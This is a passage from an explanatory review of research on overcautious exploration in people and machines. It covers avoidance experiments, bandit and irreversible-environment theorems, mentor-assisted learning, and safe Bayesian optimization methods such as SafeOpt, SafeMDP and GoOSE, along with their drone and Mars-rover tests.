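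Liquin and Gopnik then tested whether the difference lay in the evidence or in the people by choosing the evidence themselves. They showed 70 adults and 64 children aged four and five the results for either all four kinds of block or only three. Adults had sampled roughly three kinds when choosing freely, and the results for the three kinds shown fitted both the full rule and a simpler one. Among adults, 43% inferred the full rule after seeing four kinds and 6% after seeing three. Among children, the figures were 59% and 16%. They then told each group a rule that fitted what it had seen and let people choose blocks themselves. Adults avoided 93% of the losing blocks and only 7% of the winning ones.

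Together, these studies support all three findings. Adults tried too few blocks to find the rule, most ended up with a false one, and extra evidence changed what they believed. Its effect on their choices is less direct, because by then they were acting on a rule the experimenters had taught them.

Adults nearly always tried blocks they expected to win, even on the first few trials, when they had little or no evidence about them. This suggests they were avoiding expected losses rather than uncertainty itself. Their behaviour is therefore closer to the hot stove effect than to that of the delivery robot, which refuses to enter the corridor that its best estimate favours.

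### False beliefs that cost little

People can also keep a false belief without any fear of loss. *The road not taken* (2026) describes an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which two options were equally good, but players saw one more often at the start and came to think the two differed. When both options paid off 75% of the time, players tended to settle on one early and keep the mistaken belief, but when both paid off only 25% of the time, they sampled both fairly evenly and corrected it. Players in the 75% version explored too little to correct their belief, but more data would not have earned them anything, because neither option was better.

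A low opinion of untried options can even be useful. *Why so gloomy?* reports a game in which people chose repeatedly among options with fixed but unknown payoff rates, and afterwards underestimated the options they had not chosen. The players acted as if the rates might change over time. In simulations, low expectations increased the long-run earnings of learners who made the same mistake and used a simple, partly random rule for choosing. The experiment therefore shows that the players underestimated some options, but it does not show that correcting this belief alone would have improved their choices.

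### Simulated learners

Computer models reproduce the human results. In *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, Eiser, Fazio and colleagues (2003) trained a small neural network on the BeanFest beans. The network learned to classify every bean correctly when it received feedback on all of them. When it received feedback only on beans it "ate" (those for which its output exceeded a threshold), it identified nearly all of the bad beans but only 70% of the good ones. The network had no emotions and no built-in bias towards bad news, so one-sided feedback was enough to produce the error.

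People also had a bias that the network lacked. They tended to call new beans bad when the beans lay midway between known good and known bad ones, even after full feedback. The network also called many new beans bad, but its mistakes about the original beans accounted for this.

Rich and Gureckis ran a stricter test on ALCOVE, a model of human category learning that gradually gives more weight to features that have helped it predict results. They ran each version of the model 1,000 times on a game with four features, in which good options earned 1 point and bad ones lost 5. One version got feedback only on the options it approached, and it permanently avoided some good ones. Another version got feedback on the same proportion of trials, picked at random, and it escaped the trap. Since both versions got the same amount of data, the trap came from letting the model's own choices determine which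 options it got feedback on.

The model's selective attention also contributed to the trap. Without it, the model learned more slowly to avoid bad options but came close to the best possible score by the end. With full feedback, however, selective attention improved performance. Selective attention can therefore make learning efficient when data arrive regardless of the learner's choices, but it can trap the learner when the data depend on those choices.

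Howard's robots are weaker evidence. The grids in his catalogue, including the one for exploration paralysis, illustrate how a robot could get stuck. One of them can be checked by hand. A robot always moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest fear score. It starts in cell A, which scores 0.1. Cell B, next to it, scores 0.3 and A's other neighbours score 0.9, so the robot moves to B. B's other neighbours score 0.4, so the robot moves back to A, and it repeats these two moves forever. The example shows a loop that follows from fixed scores, but it doesn't involve learning.

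Howard also ran numerical experiments on lasting avoidance after a bad experience, which he too describes as illustrative. A robot may have full information about where the food is and still take long detours around a safe route, because a learned penalty outweighs everything else when it chooses its next step. The detours come from the weight it gives to an old experience, not from a lack of information about food. The experiments show that a machine can behave this way, but they don't measure how often real robots do or whether more data would change that behavior.

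### Greedy and pessimistic learners

For simpler learners, mathematicians can prove how likely failure is. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it does not know. A greedy agent always picks the option with the best average so far. Suppose one option pays off 60% of the time and another 40%, and the agent has tried each once. There is a 16% chance that the better option failed and the worse one paid off. In that case, the better option's average is zero and the worse one's stays above zero, so the agent never tries the better option again.

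With longer records, the better option rarely fails every time. After ten trials of each option, this happens in only about one case in 10,000. But the agent can also get stuck after a less extreme run of bad luck. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bandit Social Learning* that the chance of lasting failure for greedy agents is at least roughly proportional to the difference between the two average payoffs, and does not shrink exponentially as the starting record grows. Lasting failure here means that all but a few choices go to the worse option.

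In their model, customers arrive one after another, read all the earlier reviews, and choose between two products. Each customer wants the best product for themselves and doesn't care about informing later customers. Mathematically, the customers together behave like a single learner that never explores to improve its future choices.

Banihashem and colleagues prove a similar minimum failure rate for pessimistic customers, whether their pessimism is slight, strong, or varies between customers, so pessimism does not protect against this kind of failure. Greedy and pessimistic agents both explore too little, and more data would have changed their choice. But a pessimistic agent, unlike a greedy one, can fail even when it has correctly judged which option is better.

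Mild optimism is not a complete cure either. The model has a parameter, η (eta), that sets how wide a range of values a customer considers plausible. The true average lies within that range with probability at least

1 − e^(−2η)

so an ordinary 95% interval corresponds to an η of about 1.5. If every customer's judgement stays within such a range, the chance of failure is at least e^(−cη) for some constant c, however many customers arrive. Regret can therefore keep growing in proportion to their number. To match the best known algorithms, optimists need a range that widens as the number of customers grows, with η roughly in line with its logarithm. For 10,000 customers that is about 9, which makes the range about two and a half times as wide as the 95% interval.

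It is enough for a fixed share of customers to be optimistic, because the others can learn from their reviews. In the bound that Banihashem and colleagues prove, halving the share of optimists doubles one part of the total regret but doesn't change the part that grows with the number of customers. The optimists can take on this role because a bad choice in the model leads to only one disappointing purchase, and the next customer still has all the same options.

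## Why not simply let the agent explore?

Most proofs that exploration works assume, as the model of customers and reviews does, that the agent can return to its earlier state after anything it tries. Those proofs no longer apply if a fall down a lift shaft would permanently disable the delivery robot. A robot that explores freely may then do much worse than one that never leaves the west wing.

### What the guarantees take for granted

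An optimistic agent visits whatever is unfamiliar. If it can always return, it loses a limited amount of reward on each disappointing visit and needs relatively few visits to learn what it needs to know, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. But if a visit traps the agent, it loses some reward in every later round, and its total regret grows in proportion to the length of the run.

Some theorists rule this out by having someone return the agent to its starting point at regular intervals. Others assume that the agent can reach every state from every other state, a property called ergodicity or communication. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, informally describe an ergodic environment as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The environment of a robot helicopter learning to fly is not ergodic, because the helicopter cannot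 recover from a crash by itself. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present the assumption as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in practice.

The assumption is still common. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) presents an algorithm whose regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, at the lowest possible rate, but it works only in communicating environments. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that without an assumption of this kind, low regret can be impossible even for an agent that knows its environment is one of a short list. It adds that most methods with performance guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable.

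The danger builds up over time. If the risk of entering a trap at step t is ε_t, then

chance of still being free after t steps = (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε_t)

An agent that faces a constant 0.1% risk of death per step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000. It can explore forever and still have a fair chance of survival only if the risk falls quickly. For example, its chance of survival stays above one-half if the risks at successive steps are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, but falls toward zero if they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

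*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) uses this formula and measures the effect in simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm learned to push an object across a table while the experimenters moved the target progressively closer to the edge. The share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95% without resets, but stayed at zero with them. To test whether the harder task itself caused the rise, the experimenters added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but none ended up permanently out of reach.

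In a second task, an agent had to get past a region that pulled it in. Shaik and Venkataraman trained an override to steer the agent away when it seemed likely to get stuck. For a small region, this cut the share of trapped runs from 63% to zero, but for a large one only from 89% to 88%. They also tried an override that had perfect information from the simulator about which states were recoverable. It kept the agent from getting trapped at every region size, but with the two largest regions the agent never reached the goal, although a safe route existed.

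### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, capture the difficulty in a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It has tried neither, has no data that distinguish them, and cannot reverse its choice.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per round in Heaven and 0 in Hell. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, its expected reward is half a point per round lower than the best policy's, however long it runs. Favouring one action increases the expected loss if that action leads to Hell. Anything the agent learns after the first step comes too late to use. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) uses a nearly identical example, with one starting state and two permanent end states, to show that there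 may be no policy that learns successfully in every environment under consideration.

Now suppose the agent can also wait, which safely earns 0.5 per round but provides no new information. Suppose too that a single untried action leads to Heaven with probability q and otherwise to Hell. The agent expects to earn q per round by trying it, so it should try only if q is above one-half. The number of rounds doesn't matter, because a longer future increases the gain from Heaven and the loss from Hell by the same factor. But in the bank and restaurant cases, a longer future makes a trial more worthwhile, because the loss from one bad loan or meal stays the same however many follow.

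One way around the problem is to judge an agent only against the best it could do from its current position. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell then counts as a success, since every action there yields the same reward. This standard is very lenient, but even an agent guaranteed to meet it faces a serious danger.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment (roughly, one that a computer could simulate), its expected reward approaches the best available from its current position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under one assumption about the real environment, such an agent will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

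The theorem by Cohen and colleagues says that any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never gets a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with more than a negligible chance. The paper's title comes from applying this to the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer do anything that might destroy it. The word doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself, but a robot or an autopilot would have to lose most of its normal abilities before it could no longer do so.

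Suppose, for the sake of the proof, that the agent keeps having the opportunity to take some course of action, such as stepping off a ledge, but does it only three times ever. There is a second environment that is identical to the real one until the fourth step off the ledge, then gives maximum reward forever. The agent never takes that fourth step, so everything it observes fits both environments. In the second one, it repeatedly passes up the maximum reward, so it is not close to optimal there. This contradicts its guarantee, which covers every computable environment, including the second one. The agent must therefore step off a fourth time, and by the same argument a fifth, and so on forever.

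If each attempt has at least a chance ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, that limit is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Exploration can never stop here because an imagined environment rewards one more try. The dogmatic prior has the opposite effect, since its imagined environment punishes any departure from a policy and so stops exploration.

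The proof assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum. This excludes, for example, an environment whose designers have decided to give the agent nearly full reward from now on. An agent that recognised it was in such an environment could safely stop exploring, because no imagined environment could offer much more. Under this assumption, an agent can still receive full reward infinitely often, as long as such rewards do not fill nearly all of the future it cares about.

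Cohen and colleagues add that the same thing happens to all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, even without this assumption. One of them uses Thompson sampling, which picks a world model at random, in proportion to its current weight, and acts for a while as if that model were true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling as a partial remedy for AIXI's failure to become optimal, but the method carries this danger. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap, the Thompson sampler and two other asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into one.

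The theorem covers only what happens eventually, so an agent might last longer than anyone needs it. It also applies only to agents with a guarantee for every computable environment. A designer willing to rule out worlds where the thousandth step off a ledge leads to heaven can build an agent that stops testing the ledge. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring. One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

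### Why occasional help may not be enough

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that letting an agent ask someone which action is safe, rather than try actions to find out, does not by itself solve the problem. In the paper's model, the agent faces a new situation in each of T rounds and either acts or asks a mentor, a person or trusted policy that shows it what to do. The payoff for a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, and regret is the mentor's probability minus the agent's.

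The agent can also learn from similar cases. If it copies what the mentor did in another situation, the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. Even so, Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that, in the worst case, the agent almost certainly fails to avoid a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

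In the bad case, each situation is a random point on a line between 0 and 1. The line has equal sections, each with one perfectly safe action and one slightly risky one. Which action is safe varies independently between sections, so advice in one section doesn't help in any other. The risky action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, which keeps it within the limit that L sets.

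Suppose L is 1 and there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections contain no question. They account for about 900,000 rounds, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of those rounds. Each wrong guess has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so after 450,000 wrong guesses the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

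If there were as many sections as rounds, each wrong guess would carry so little risk that even an agent that always guessed wrong would have about a 78% chance of survival. The proof therefore uses more sections than the agent can ask about, but far fewer than there are rounds.

The result applies to a setting that is a worst case in two respects. No action is known to be safe everywhere, so the agent can't just stand still. The mentor's behaviour also follows no pattern the agent could learn from a limited number of answers. Plaut and colleagues obtain much better results when the mentor's behaviour does follow such a pattern.

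### When staying put is right

If free exploration can be ruinous, some agents should stop exploring, and some should never start. In *Rationally Biased Learning*, De Lara (2017) shows that this can be true even when no error is fatal. A walker can cross a patch of grass that may hide a snake, or make a long detour. A bite is painful but not deadly. Crossing reveals whether there was a snake that day, while the detour reveals nothing. If the walker knew the chance of a snake, the best rule would be to cross whenever it was below

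critical probability = (cost of detour − cost of safe crossing) / (cost of bite − cost of safe crossing)

where the cost of a bite includes the crossing itself.

De Lara's walker has to learn the chance of a snake. The best strategy uses the Gittins index, a score for the risky option that includes the value of the information gained by taking it. The walker crosses as long as the index is higher than the payoff from the detour. A safe crossing never lowers the index, so only a bite can make the walker stop. Once the walker stops, the detour provides no new data, so the index stays the same. An optimal walker therefore crosses forever, never crosses, or crosses for a time and then stops for good. If the true chance of a snake is below the critical probability, a walker who stops will overestimate that chance for the rest of their life.

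Suppose a safe crossing takes 4 minutes, the detour takes 10, and a bite adds an hour. The critical probability is 6/60, or 10%. The walker believes the grass is either quiet, with a snake on 5% of crossings, or infested, with one on 50%. Crossing quiet grass takes 7 minutes on average, which saves 3, while crossing infested grass takes 34, which loses 24. The walker has 20 trips to make and starts with odds of four to one that the grass is quiet. Crossing until the first bite would save an average of about 21 minutes over the 20 trips, so the walker tries it, and a snake bites on the first day.

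A bite is ten times as likely in infested grass, so the odds are now 10 to 4 that the grass is infested, or about 71%. The next decision depends on two amounts:

cost of another trial = 0.714 × 24 − 0.286 × 3 = 16.3 minutes

value of what it reveals = at most 0.286 × 3 × 18 = 15.4 minutes

The second figure assumes that one more crossing would settle the question. If it showed that the grass is quiet, the walker would save 3 minutes on each of the 18 trips still to come. Even under this assumption, the expected loss from the crossing outweighs the value of the information, and waiting would only leave fewer trips on which to use it. The walker should therefore take the detour every time from now on. If the grass is quiet and the bite was bad luck, this correct decision wastes 57 minutes.

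With 200 trips left, the same walker should go back to the grass. The walker could cross up to eight more times, switching permanently to the detour at the first bite but continuing to use the grass if all eight crossings are safe. This saves about 68 minutes on average compared with always taking the detour. Permanent avoidance is therefore sensible with 19 trips left but a trap with 200, even though the walker's evidence and beliefs are the same.

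### A test for telling a trap from restraint

The example suggests a general test. Avoidance is a trap if some available trial, or series of trials, would bring more benefit than loss over the agent's remaining time, and sensible restraint otherwise. A quick check is to compare the value of perfect information with the loss from a single trial. If the information is worth less, restraint is right. If it is worth more, someone still needs to find a plan whose benefit exceeds its loss, since a real trial rarely resolves all the uncertainty.

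The delivery robot with the heavy uncertainty penalty fails the test. It estimates that the east corridor is two minutes faster, so it expects to lose nothing by going there, even before counting what it would learn. The robot with a 1% belief in a lift shaft passes if it would lose more than about 60,600 points in a fall. But the test applies to the trial with the smallest expected loss that anyone can arrange. If a technician could check the corridor in five minutes, the robot would not have to risk anything, and continuing to avoid the corridor without that check would be a trap.

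The test also depends on whose beliefs go into it. An agent with a dogmatic prior passes when judged by its own beliefs, because it expects any trial to end in disaster. Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is optimal under some prior, so requiring a policy to be optimal given the agent's beliefs doesn't rule out any policy. Someone other than the agent should be able to defend the probabilities, with evidence such as accident records or a floor plan. The robot's owners would need to ask where the 1% came from before accepting that the robot should stay in the west wing.

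The test is based on what people could reasonably have known when they made a decision, so a decision that passes can still turn out badly, as it does for the walker beside quiet grass.

### Assumptions that can break the deadlock

In Heaven or Hell, nothing the agent knows bears on the untried action, and no one can help. Real problems are often less bleak, and each of these assumptions gives the agent a way to learn about an option without staking everything on it:

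- Smoothness: similar states have similar results, so data from the edge of the known area are informative about the next step. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a simulated rover uses this to explore around a crater that it could not leave if it entered.
- A fallback policy: the agent has a known, conservative way of acting that it can switch to in time. Moldovan and Abbeel require that the agent could return home with a chosen probability whenever someone recalled it. It isn't enough to know that one of two routes leads home without knowing which.
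- Prior data: someone already has records of the avoided option, or knows the safety limits, and conditions have not changed since.
- A mentor: someone knows which actions are safe, and the agent can learn the pattern from a limited number of answers. Under assumptions of this kind, Plaut and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper that an agent can approach the mentor's performance while asking less and less often.
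- Limited exposure: someone arranges the trial so that no single error does lasting harm. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents, who can accept a broken arm but not a broken neck. It helps only if what the agent learns under protection remains true without it.

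## Can an agent expand what it knows to be safe one step at a time?

Someone learning to fly a model helicopter spins the blades just fast enough to lift it off the ground, then puts it straight back down. After a few repeats, the learner tries the steering, but stays low enough that the helicopter would still land safely if the power were cut. Moldovan and Abbeel use this example to show how people explore without free trial and error. Each new thing the learner tries goes only slightly beyond what has already worked.

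SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, formalizes this habit. It searches for the best setting of a machine, one trial at a time, and tries only settings that are safe with high probability, given its data and assumptions. These settings make up its certified safe set, which starts small and grows as results come in. SafeOpt removes one of the three conditions for a pessimism trap because it assumes that a trial at one setting also provides information about nearby settings.

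### How SafeOpt certifies a setting

Before the first trial, engineers supply a starting safe set, which can be a single safe setting that performs badly. They also choose a safety margin to measure in each trial, which is positive when the trial is safe and negative when it is not. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, the margin could be based on the smallest distance between the two during the trial. Finally, the engineers supply a Lipschitz constant, L, which is an upper bound on how fast the margin can change as the setting changes.

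After each trial, SafeOpt updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown curve. The model gives an estimate of the margin at every setting and a range of plausible values around it. The range is narrow near settings that the algorithm has tried and wide far away from them. SafeOpt certifies a new setting x if some setting x′ in the safe set satisfies

lower bound at x′ − L × (distance from x′ to x) ≥ 0

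The left side is the worst plausible margin at x′, minus the most that the margin could fall between x′ and x.

Certification alone would not prevent a trap, because an agent could certify many settings and keep using a familiar one. SafeOpt therefore uses pessimistic estimates to limit which settings it may try, then optimistic estimates of what it could learn to choose among them. Its candidates are "expanders", where a result at the top of the plausible range would certify a new setting, and settings that might turn out to be the best found so far. It tries the candidate with the widest plausible range.

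### A worked example

Suppose the delivery robot can adjust the stiffness of the springs under its parcel tray. The factory setting is 0, and stiffer springs let the robot drive faster. The margin is how much more the tray could shake before a parcel fell off. L is 1, so changing the stiffness by 0.1 changes the margin by at most 0.1.

| Setting tried | Lower bound on the margin | Certified up to |
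|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

After some trips at the factory setting, the lower bound on the margin there is 0.5. At worst, the margin falls to zero at a stiffness of 0.5, so the robot certifies everything up to that point. It then tries 0.5, the certified setting it has the least information about. The lower bound there is 0.4, which extends the safe set to 0.9. A trial at 0.9 extends it to 1.0. A robot that used the setting with the highest lower bound would have stayed at 0.

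Now suppose that the springs resonate with the wheels at settings between 1.1 and 1.4 and shake the parcels off, while every setting above 1.4 is safe and better than any below 1.1. The robot can get closer and closer to 1.1 but not past it. The margin is zero at 1.1, so with an L of 1 it is at most 0.1 at 1.0 and at most 0.05 at 1.05. A correct lower bound is never higher than the true margin, so trials below the unsafe gap cannot certify anything beyond 1.1, however many there are and however narrow the gap is. The robot is in a pessimism trap because it can never certify, and so never tries, the better settings above 1.4.

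### What the guarantee covers

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended SafeOpt to machines with several safety limits, such as one on shaking and another on speed. They proved that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, no trial in the whole run breaks any of the limits. With the same probability, after a finite number of trials, the algorithm's best setting is almost as good as the best one it could reach safely.

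That set contains everything the algorithm could certify from its starting point if it knew the margins to within a small error ε. In the spring example, the set ends just short of 1.1, so the guarantee holds even though the robot never finds the better settings above 1.4. Halving ε at least quadruples the number of trials the theorem allows for.

The proof assumes that the starting set really is safe, that there is a finite list of settings, that large measurement errors are rare and that L is correct. It also assumes that the margin belongs to a particular family of smooth functions and that the engineers know an upper limit, B, on a measure of its overall roughness. The technical name for this measure is the norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The plausible range at each setting is then the model's estimate plus or minus its standard deviation multiplied by

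B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where σ describes the size of the measurement errors, δ is the allowed chance of failure and γ is the most that the trials so far could have revealed about the margin. A larger B makes every range wider, which lowers the lower bounds and slows the expansion.

### Tuning a drone

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a small four-rotor drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. In the first experiment, the drone had to move one metre sideways, and the algorithm tuned two numbers in the drone's controller. The permitted values deliberately included some that would certainly have caused a crash. The safety rule was that no trial should perform much worse than the starting values. The algorithm never broke this rule in 30 trials, and it found values that gave a fast, smooth response.

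The second experiment used a more complex controller and scored it by how closely the drone followed its target. When this score was also the only safety measure, the algorithm moved towards aggressive values that amplified noise in the sensor readings, and the drone crashed. After the team added a limit on how fast the drone could rotate, the algorithm stopped expanding before it reached dangerous values. Certification worked as designed in both runs, but it protects only against failures that show up in the chosen safety measures.

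In a later experiment, the drone flew in a circle, first at 1 metre per second. Berkenkamp and colleagues assumed that the margins changed smoothly with speed, so they could use data from slow flights to certify controller values for slightly faster ones. They raised the speed to 1.8 metres per second without an unsafe trial.

The theorem's guarantee did not fully apply to these flights. Berkenkamp and colleagues found a suitable L hard to specify, so they left it out and certified settings directly from the model's ranges. They also replaced the formula for the multiplier with a fixed value, 2 in the first experiment. They note that a fixed multiplier roughly limits the risk of failure in each trial but not over the whole run.

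### When the numbers are wrong

If engineers set L too low, the algorithm certifies unsafe settings. Suppose they had guessed 0.4 for the springs, when the true value is 1. The lower bound of 0.5 at the factory setting would then have certified everything up to 1.25, which is inside the gap. SafeOpt tends to try the edge of its safe set early on, so the second setting it tried could have thrown parcels on the floor. The robot would have had no warning, because measuring only one setting gave it no evidence of how steeply the margin could fall.

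If L is too high, expansion stalls early. Suppose the springs have settings 0.1 apart and the engineers guess an L of 5. The robot then needs a lower bound on the margin of at least 0.5 to certify the next setting. If the true margin at a stiffness of 0.5 is 0.45, the robot can't move past that setting, however often it repeats the trial.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that estimating L from data requires trials, which already have to be safe before L is known. They consider L more manageable than B because L has a plain physical meaning, a maximum rate of change, which B lacks. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that there is currently no way to derive B from what engineers typically know about a machine, and that algorithms whose safety depends on B cannot be guaranteed to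 be safe in practice.

Researchers have often avoided the problem by using a fixed multiplier, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of used some such shortcut, which invalidates the guarantee. To test whether this matters, they generated 100 random functions and 10,000 noisy data sets for each, and used a multiplier of 2. On average, the true function left the plausible range at one or more points in about 27% of the data sets, although the rate varied enormously between functions.

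They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, and 2,862 of the runs included unsafe trials. These failures occurred because the plausible ranges were too narrow. L was not the cause, since they had set it 10% above the function's steepest slope. The test was fairly demanding, because the safety limit was only a little below the function's average value, which made unsafe settings common, but SafeOpt is meant for machines that must not fail even once.

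The older theoretical formulas have the opposite fault. According to Fiedler and colleagues, they can give ranges so wide that the algorithm cannot explore at all. An engineer who uses them to avoid the shortcut's risk of breaking the machine could therefore find that the machine never leaves its starting set.

Fiedler and colleagues offer two remedies. One is a tighter formula, calculated from the collected data, which keeps the guarantee but still needs B. The other is an algorithm called LoSBO, whose safety rule uses L instead of B. In their simulations, LoSBO stayed safe and outperformed the existing methods on several types of function.

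Another approach is to estimate B during the run instead of guessing it. *PACSBO* (2024) does this separately for different regions, so it can take larger steps where the margin changes slowly. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds statistical guarantees for the estimate and applies its method to simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum, a pole that a machine has to keep upright. Both methods still assume that the margin belongs to the right family of smooth functions.

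### Getting back again

A robot can change its spring setting from 0 to 0.9 directly, but to reach the far end of a corridor it has to pass through everything in between. It also has to be able to leave. Suppose the east corridor has a fire door that locks behind anyone who goes through. The floor beyond may be safe to stand on, but a robot that enters will be stuck there until somebody finds it.

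*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* adds two requirements to certification. The agent must be able to reach the new state from its current safe set, and it must be able to return through states it has also certified. The resulting algorithm, SafeMDP, explores the whole safely reachable area with high probability, under assumptions like those of SafeOpt. The algorithm also has to know in advance where each move leads, so only the safety of the moves is uncertain.

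The paper tests SafeMDP with a simulated rover on an elevation map of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the safety limit was set lower, at 25. It started on a plain between a hill and a crater that it could not climb out of. Each version ran for 525 rounds or until it attempted an unsafe move.

| Version of the algorithm | Result |
|---|---|
| Full SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
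| No preference for expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| No requirement to be able to return | Soon reached a place with no safe way onward |
| No safety limit | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The rover in the second row comes closest to a pessimism trap. It had the same safety rules as the full version and could enlarge its safe set, but it always tried the safe move it was most uncertain about, whether or not the result could help enlarge that set.

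Moldovan and Abbeel had studied returnability four years earlier, in a setting where the agent may not know where its moves lead. They argue that safety depends on the whole plan, so labelling individual places as safe or unsafe is not enough. For example, a weak bridge might be acceptable to cross once but not fifty times. Deciding whether a safe plan exists is, in general, computationally intractable (NP-hard), so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly but that may reject some safe plans.

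In a Mars simulation, a rover had 15,000 steps to explore an area of two square kilometres. With no safety requirement, it soon got stuck in a crater, having reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units of entropy. When it had to keep a 98% chance of being able to return, the reduction was 7,680. At 90% it was 12,660, and at 70% it was 35,975. At 100%, the rover could not explore at all. These figures come from a single map, but they show that a safety rule can increase exploration by keeping the agent mobile, and that requiring the last few percentage points of safety can greatly reduce exploration.

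### Exploring only on the way to a goal

SafeOpt and SafeMDP try to determine whether everything within reach is safe. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes SafeOpt's expansion as "undirected". A delivery robot that worked this way would inspect every storeroom off the east corridor, even if it only needed a route to the laboratory.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, address this with an algorithm called GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), which keeps two sets. The pessimistic safe set contains everything the agent has certified as safe using the lower bounds. The optimistic safe set uses the upper bounds and contains everything the agent might later certify.

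An ordinary planning algorithm, with no safety rules of its own, then proposes a destination from the optimistic set. If the destination is also in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there. If not, the agent takes measurements at certified places that could help certify the destination or the path to it. This continues until the destination is certified or drops out of the optimistic set. If it drops out, the planner proposes another.

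The delivery robot would propose the laboratory as its goal and check the corridor a few metres at a time, ignoring the storerooms. The storerooms would not be certified as safe, but that wouldn't matter until a parcel arrived for one of them. The robot could then resume exploring from where it stopped.

GoOSE can drop a destination from the optimistic set even if it is safe. If the planner proposed a spring setting of 2.0, GoOSE would eventually discard it because no permitted trial could certify any setting beyond the gap as safe.

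Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeMDP on 800 artificial maps. GoOSE needed about 40% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path to the goal. On larger maps of 16 places on Mars, it needed 30% as many measurements and had 13% of the exploration cost. Its advantage was greater there because a bigger map has more places that don't matter for the route. As in the drone flights, the experiments used a fixed multiplier and no L. For each Mars map, the model also started with 1,000 noisy measurements, of the kind a satellite could provide, which helped set its assumptions about how rough the ground was.

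### Faster calculations

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate. Update time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so an update with ten times as many measurements takes about a thousand times as long. This is a problem for a rover with a small on-board computer.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, keeps running totals for each cell of a map. A new measurement changes only the totals of cells within a fixed distance, called the bandwidth, so each update takes the same time however much data the agent has. The algorithm still uses pessimistic and optimistic safe sets and still requires the agent to have a way back. Its safety guarantee assumes a safe start, a known L and known results for each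 move, and doesn't require B.

Murali and colleagues tested the algorithm on a Mars map of 40 by 40 cells, about one-sixth of them unsafe, against an earlier Gaussian-process method called SNO-MDP. The new algorithm took 0.79 seconds of computing time to explore, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP. It made no unsafe moves, while SNO-MDP made one, and its average reward after exploration was 0.98, compared with 0.57.

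They also report 1,979 certified states for the new algorithm and 674 for the old one. The map has only 1,600 cells, so the first number can't be a count of distinct cells, and the claim of nearly three times as many safe states is hard to interpret. Part of any difference may also arise because the old algorithm stops exploring once the best plan seems to lie inside the safe set.

The new method expands its safe set more cautiously and needs more measurements. The reason is visible in its formula for the uncertainty on either side of an estimate:

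L × bandwidth + a term for measurement noise

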